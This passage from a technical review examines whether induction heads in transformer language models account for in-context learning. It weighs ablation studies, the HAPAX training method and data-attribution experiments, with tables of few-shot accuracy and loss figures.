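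The smeared-key experiment partly answers this objection. A one-layer model can't combine heads across layers, yet it showed the jump once it had smeared keys. In very small models, then, the improvement doesn't require a general ability to combine layers. But larger models have many more heads and can combine them in ways that small models can't. Above some size, other combinations of heads could together contribute more than induction heads do, which Olsson and colleagues consider the most compelling alternative.

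The constant token-loss difference after the jump is also limited evidence that the same mechanism continues to produce it. Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, and further training lowers these to 3.0 and 2.6. The difference is 0.4 nats both times. But the model now predicts the 50th token much better, so the easiest improvements may already have been made, and a further 0.4 nats could require more sophisticated mechanisms. The difference could therefore come from induction heads at first and largely from something else by the end. For this reason, the team considers its case stronger for the time of the jump than for the finished model.

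### Which kind of in-context learning the evidence concerns

All of the measurements over training concern the token-loss difference on ordinary passages, not few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't depend on a particular selection of tasks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average. The labelling task comes closest to a few-shot test, but they used it only to examine one head in a large model. The 2022 results therefore can't date the start of few-shot learning, which Yin and Steinhardt later found depends mainly on function-vector heads.

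The measure also leaves out anything a model gains from the first 50 tokens, although large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten. The choice of the 500th token matters less. When the team compared the last of 8,192 tokens with various earlier positions, the difference still varied little between models. So "most in-context learning" in the 2022 hypothesis means most of the further improvement between an early position and a much later one.

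## Later tests of the link between induction heads and in-context learning

The idea that in-context learning begins with induction heads can mean that both appear at the same time, that other kinds of in-context learning can't develop until induction heads have formed, or that induction heads account for most of the finished model's in-context learning. The 2022 evidence concerned the token-loss difference, so it didn't settle any of these claims for few-shot accuracy. Researchers have since tested them by ablating heads in larger models and by training models that don't benefit from copying.

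### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly. They took the 1 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 10 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and replaced their outputs with averages. In one task, the examples label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". In another, "Foo" labels a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") and "Bar" labels furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier").

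| Task for Llama-3-8B | Intact | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without random 1% | Induction attention blocked in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 65.3% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 5 examples | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

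The last column shows the effect of leaving the heads in place but stopping them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. This did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, so their contribution seems to depend on that attention. Results were similar for InternLM2-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. The effect also appeared in ordinary classification. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, removing the top induction heads erased 64 percent of what Llama gained from ten examples, compared with 12 percent for random heads.

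Yin and Steinhardt at first found something similar. In their 12 models, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. Because induction and function-vector scores are correlated, they then repeated the ablations. This time, they spared the 2 percent of heads with the highest function-vector scores when removing induction heads, and the 2 percent with the highest induction scores when removing function-vector heads.

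With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, removing either kind had about the same effect, and the difference between them grew with model size.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on the answers to few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures only attention. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, which reduces this advantage but probably doesn't remove it. Excluding heads that have both functions also can't determine which function matters in those heads.

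Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads, so some of the damage they measured may come from heads that perform both induction and function-vector roles. Blocking attention doesn't rule this out, since a head that summarises the task presumably has to attend to the labels too. The tasks also differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the right label is normally in the prompt, so a model can copy the label of the most similar example. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as giving the opposite of a new word, require an answer that no example contains.

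Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the exclusion test on three models based on a 3-billion-weight design. One was an ordinary transformer, one started with four layers and grew by copying them, and one ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But removing many induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, so the importance of induction heads also depends on how a model gets its depth. Each design had only one training run.

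On current evidence, induction heads are not the main mechanism of few-shot learning in fully trained models with more than about a billion parameters. They may still matter a great deal for tasks where the prompt contains the answer.

### Why the token-loss difference gives the opposite ranking

Removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did in all but the smaller of Yin and Steinhardt's models, though the gap narrowed in the largest. Kapl and colleagues found the same ranking, and their measurements of the loss at every position in the text help explain it. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in a passage, and the increase then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads raised the loss less early on, but the increase grew with position.

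The token-loss difference is the loss at one token position minus the loss at another, so damage that raises both losses equally does not change it. The table shows an example with invented losses in nats.

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

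Here the function-vector heads matter more at both positions, but the token-loss difference doesn't register their removal at all.

As in the 2022 ablations, a larger difference in loss between early and late tokens doesn't always mean a better model. Kapl and colleagues' looped model has fewer weights than the ordinary one. Its loss fell more between token 50 and later positions, but was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the passage.

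### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to rise at around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), along with the induction scores, and kept rising for the rest of training. Function-vector scores began to climb only at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may produce the initial improvement and function-vector heads the later one.

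This is reasonable, but their evidence comes from only eight checkpoints per model. Also, in 13 of their 45 tasks, such as choosing the first word in a list, the prompt contains the answer. A model could make early progress on those by copying, even if it can't yet do the others.

Kapl and colleagues likewise found that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads, so the order is not unique to Pythia. The order of changes within the early window is harder to establish. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports scores from 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M. The previous-token score jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction and a measure of in-context learning followed within the same window. That measure is the drop in loss between the first and second copies of a random sequence. It measures copying, so it could hardly have improved without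 something like induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads. Many that ended as strong function-vector heads had early induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads, but their induction scores later fell while their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had a high function-vector score earlier. However, function-vector scores were low everywhere until fairly late, so a head had little time to acquire that function and lose it again, which makes the one-way pattern less informative.

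There are two proposed explanations for the change:

- **Induction is a stepping stone.** Heads learn the simpler mechanism first, then abandon it for one that works better on few-shot tasks. This fits the order of appearance, the deeper layers in which function-vector heads tend to sit, and the small effect of removing pure induction heads from finished models. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.
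- **Function-vector heads combine induction with something else.** A head keeps doing induction but divides its attention among more functions, so its induction score falls. But heads without significant induction scores should then matter less for few-shot accuracy, and Yin and Steinhardt found that removing them does substantial harm.

Ablating these heads on repeated random tokens before and after their induction scores fall could test the second explanation more directly. If the heads still contribute to copying afterward, they have added a new function and kept the old one. Testing the first explanation requires a model in which induction heads can't develop normally.

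### Training a model that gains nothing from copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, by Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, describes several failed attempts to keep induction heads out of a model. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads during training, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and could still copy. When they reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a 160M model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads, training stalled.

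They therefore changed what the model gains from copying. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but its training loss ignores any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. Token $x_j$ doesn't count if, at some earlier position $i$,

$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)$$

In "Mrs Dursley waved and Mrs Dursley smiled", the loss excludes only the second "Dursley", because "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred. It includes the second "Mrs", because the first did not follow "and". It also includes "smiled", where a model that copied the word after the first "Dursley" would wrongly predict "waved".

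Every token that counts towards the loss differs from all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the preceding token in the context. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for exact induction and also penalises it, because the copied token is wrong at every position that counts.

The team trained two 1B models for 19,900 steps with Pythia's design, settings and data, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens (31.7 percent) from the loss. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66 percent lower than the standard model's. It was also worse on nearly all tasks in which the prompt contains the answer. Given five examples of choosing the first of three words, the standard model got 94.9 percent right and the HAPAX model 19.1 percent.

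A control run ignored as many tokens per context as HAPAX but chose them at random. At step 5,000, the control model continued 93.5 percent of the random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7 percent for the standard model and 13.3 percent for the HAPAX model. HAPAX therefore copies poorly because of which tokens it ignores, not how many. The control run stopped at that step, so it can't show how random masking would have affected few-shot accuracy at the end of training.

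The token-loss difference fell along with copying. In two further pairs of runs, it peaked at 0.45 nats in the standard models at step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then turned negative, probably because more tokens complete a repeated pair around position 500 than around position 50, and the HAPAX models have learned to predict a different token in those cases.

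The team then recalculated the difference using only samples in which copying can't predict either token. The jump disappeared from the standard model's curve, and the two models showed no statistically clear difference. The abrupt rise that researchers had used to date the start of in-context learning therefore mostly marks the start of copying.

### Few-shot accuracy without copying

Şahin and colleagues tested few-shot learning with five examples on 34 tasks in which the model has to produce something that isn't in the question, such as a country's capital or a verb's past tense. If a task has few possible answers, the right one may still appear among the examples, so the team also ran each task with examples whose answers all differed from the correct one.

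| Tasks | Size | Standard | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34, answer may occur in the examples | 1B | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34, answer kept out of the examples | 1B | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 4 linguistic tasks | 1B | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| 8 translation tasks | 1B | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| All 34, answer may occur in the examples | 2.8B | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| All 34, answer kept out of the examples | 2.8B | 18.4% | 30.3% |

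The overall averages are hard to interpret because the first version of the test favours the standard model and the second favours the HAPAX model. Copying an earlier answer is sometimes right in the first version and always wrong in the second, and HAPAX trains a model not to repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The problem is most obvious with sentiment, which has only two labels. If the right answer is "positive" and may not occur in the examples, all five examples must be labelled "negative". From the first version to the second, the standard model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6 to 2.7 percent, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4 to 36.8 percent. Neither change is much evidence of how well the models learn a task from examples.

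The linguistic and translation tasks are a fairer test because their answers rarely repeat, so the two versions give almost identical results. The HAPAX model did better on both groups. Part of its lead may come from avoiding wrong copies, but the result makes it unlikely that losing copying hurt the model's few-shot ability much. The 2.8B models, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, showed the same pattern. But these are weak models, and both score low on many of the tasks.

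Both kinds of model also acquired this ability at similar times. In the two extra pairs of 1B runs, accuracy on prompts whose examples didn't include the answer stayed below 3 percent until about step 3,000 (6.3 billion tokens), then rose together in the standard and HAPAX models. Those runs used different hardware and a different 16-bit number format from the main pair, which makes the agreement somewhat more convincing.

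By step 3,000, the token-loss difference in the standard models had been close to its final level for well over a thousand steps. Few-shot ability on these tasks therefore didn't begin at the same time as induction heads, even in ordinary training. The HAPAX models copy much less but didn't gain this ability any sooner, which suggests that the standard models' tendency to copy wrong answers wasn't hiding an earlier start.

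These dates also cast doubt on the late start of function-vector heads in Pythia. If such heads drive few-shot accuracy, some should be working soon after step 3,000, rather than none until step 16,000. The score may detect them late because it also depends on later layers. Scoring function-vector heads at the HAPAX team's checkpoints, which are 100 steps apart, would be a good way to find out.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignores tokens that complete a pair similar to an earlier one, as judged by the model's token codes, which removes 52.5 percent of tokens from the loss. Random copying fell by 89 percent, but accuracy on the 34 tasks also fell, to 10.9 percent in the first version of the test and 12.8 percent in the second. This could mean that few-shot learning needs some copying or loose matching. The drop in accuracy could equally come from discarding more than half of the training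 signal, and the study had no control that masked this many tokens at random. The model still named 29.1 percent of capitals correctly, about as many as the standard model.

### The induction heads that remain

HAPAX weakens induction heads but doesn't eliminate them. In the main 1B run, 12 of the standard model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. In the extra runs, the counts were 8 and 9 for the standard models and 1 and 2 for the HAPAX models. Prefix matching developed gradually in the HAPAX model, over about 1,800 steps.

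Some copying seems to have returned during training. The HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 86 percent below the standard model's at step 5,000, but 66 percent below by the end. Since the model could still continue a substantial share of these sequences, it must have had some working mechanism for copying.

Many of the remaining heads use the attention pattern of induction to suppress a token rather than copy it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the standard model. This fits the training objective, because finding the token that followed last time helps rule it out. A model can therefore keep the attention pattern of induction, and even benefit from learning it, when copying doesn't help.

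Şahin and colleagues offer another reason why it survives. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and heads in later layers may pick up their information without being trained to copy. To test this, the team took the output of layer 4 from the standard model at step 5,000, which includes the output of a strong previous-token head, and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still far below an induction head's score, but the three heads that responded most were among the top five for prefix matching once the standard model was trained. Two of the HAPAX model's top three also responded. Random initial weights therefore seem to give some heads a slight tendency towards induction.

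Function-vector heads did develop under HAPAX. Removing them reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, as it does in ordinary models. The team did not report when these heads formed or whether they had induction scores beforehand, so the experiment doesn't yet distinguish between Yin and Steinhardt's two explanations.

The standard model also relied more on previous-token heads than the HAPAX model did. Removing the top two brought few-shot accuracy close to zero in the standard model but did less damage in the HAPAX model. Previous-token heads might therefore be the more important precursor in ordinary training, because both induction and other uses of context can build on them. Both competing circuits in the Markov chain experiments also needed previous-token attention.

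HAPAX is therefore good evidence that few-shot learning on non-copying tasks doesn't require the usual sudden appearance of strong induction heads. Such learning could still need a few weak induction heads, or just their matching attention without the copying.

### Making induction heads form earlier or later

Another way to test for a causal link is to change when induction heads form and see whether the timing of in-context learning changes too. Chen, Luo and Pan did this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) by changing the training data of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to an induction head's score. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of nonsense. Removing these samples (at most 10 percent of the data) made induction heads form later, and duplicating them made the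 heads form sooner. Changing the same number of random samples had little effect.

In-context learning shifted in the same direction as the heads, which Chen and colleagues call direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis. They measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50. Like HAPAX, the result supports a link between induction heads and this kind of measure. It doesn't show that the link extends to few-shot accuracy. The intervention also isn't specific to induction heads, since repetitive text could teach a model other ways to exploit repetition. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

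In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127M model on 100 million words of English, then copied its first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a model with otherwise random weights. After 30 million words of further training, the new model had 79 percent of the advantage it would have gained from copying all the trained model's layers. With six random heads in place of the circuit's six, it had 37 percent. A circuit built by hand, without copying any trained weights, gave the full advantage.

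The advantage was in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and it was mostly temporary. An ordinary model formed its own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words. The lead of a model that started with all of the trained layers then shrank from about 30 percent to 4 percent by 100 million words. If induction heads were a bottleneck for everything learned later, supplying them early might give a more lasting lead. But 100 million words is only about 140 million tokens, far too few to reach the stage at which the HAPAX team's models began to learn non-copying tasks.

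A longer version of the same experiment would test the stepping-stone idea more directly than HAPAX can. Researchers could put Fittschen and colleagues' hand-built circuit into a 1B model and train it for 20 billion tokens. If induction heads help function-vector heads to form, those heads should form, and accuracy on non-copying tasks should rise, well before they do in an ordinary run. If both changes still happen at the usual time, something other than a lack of induction heads is delaying them.
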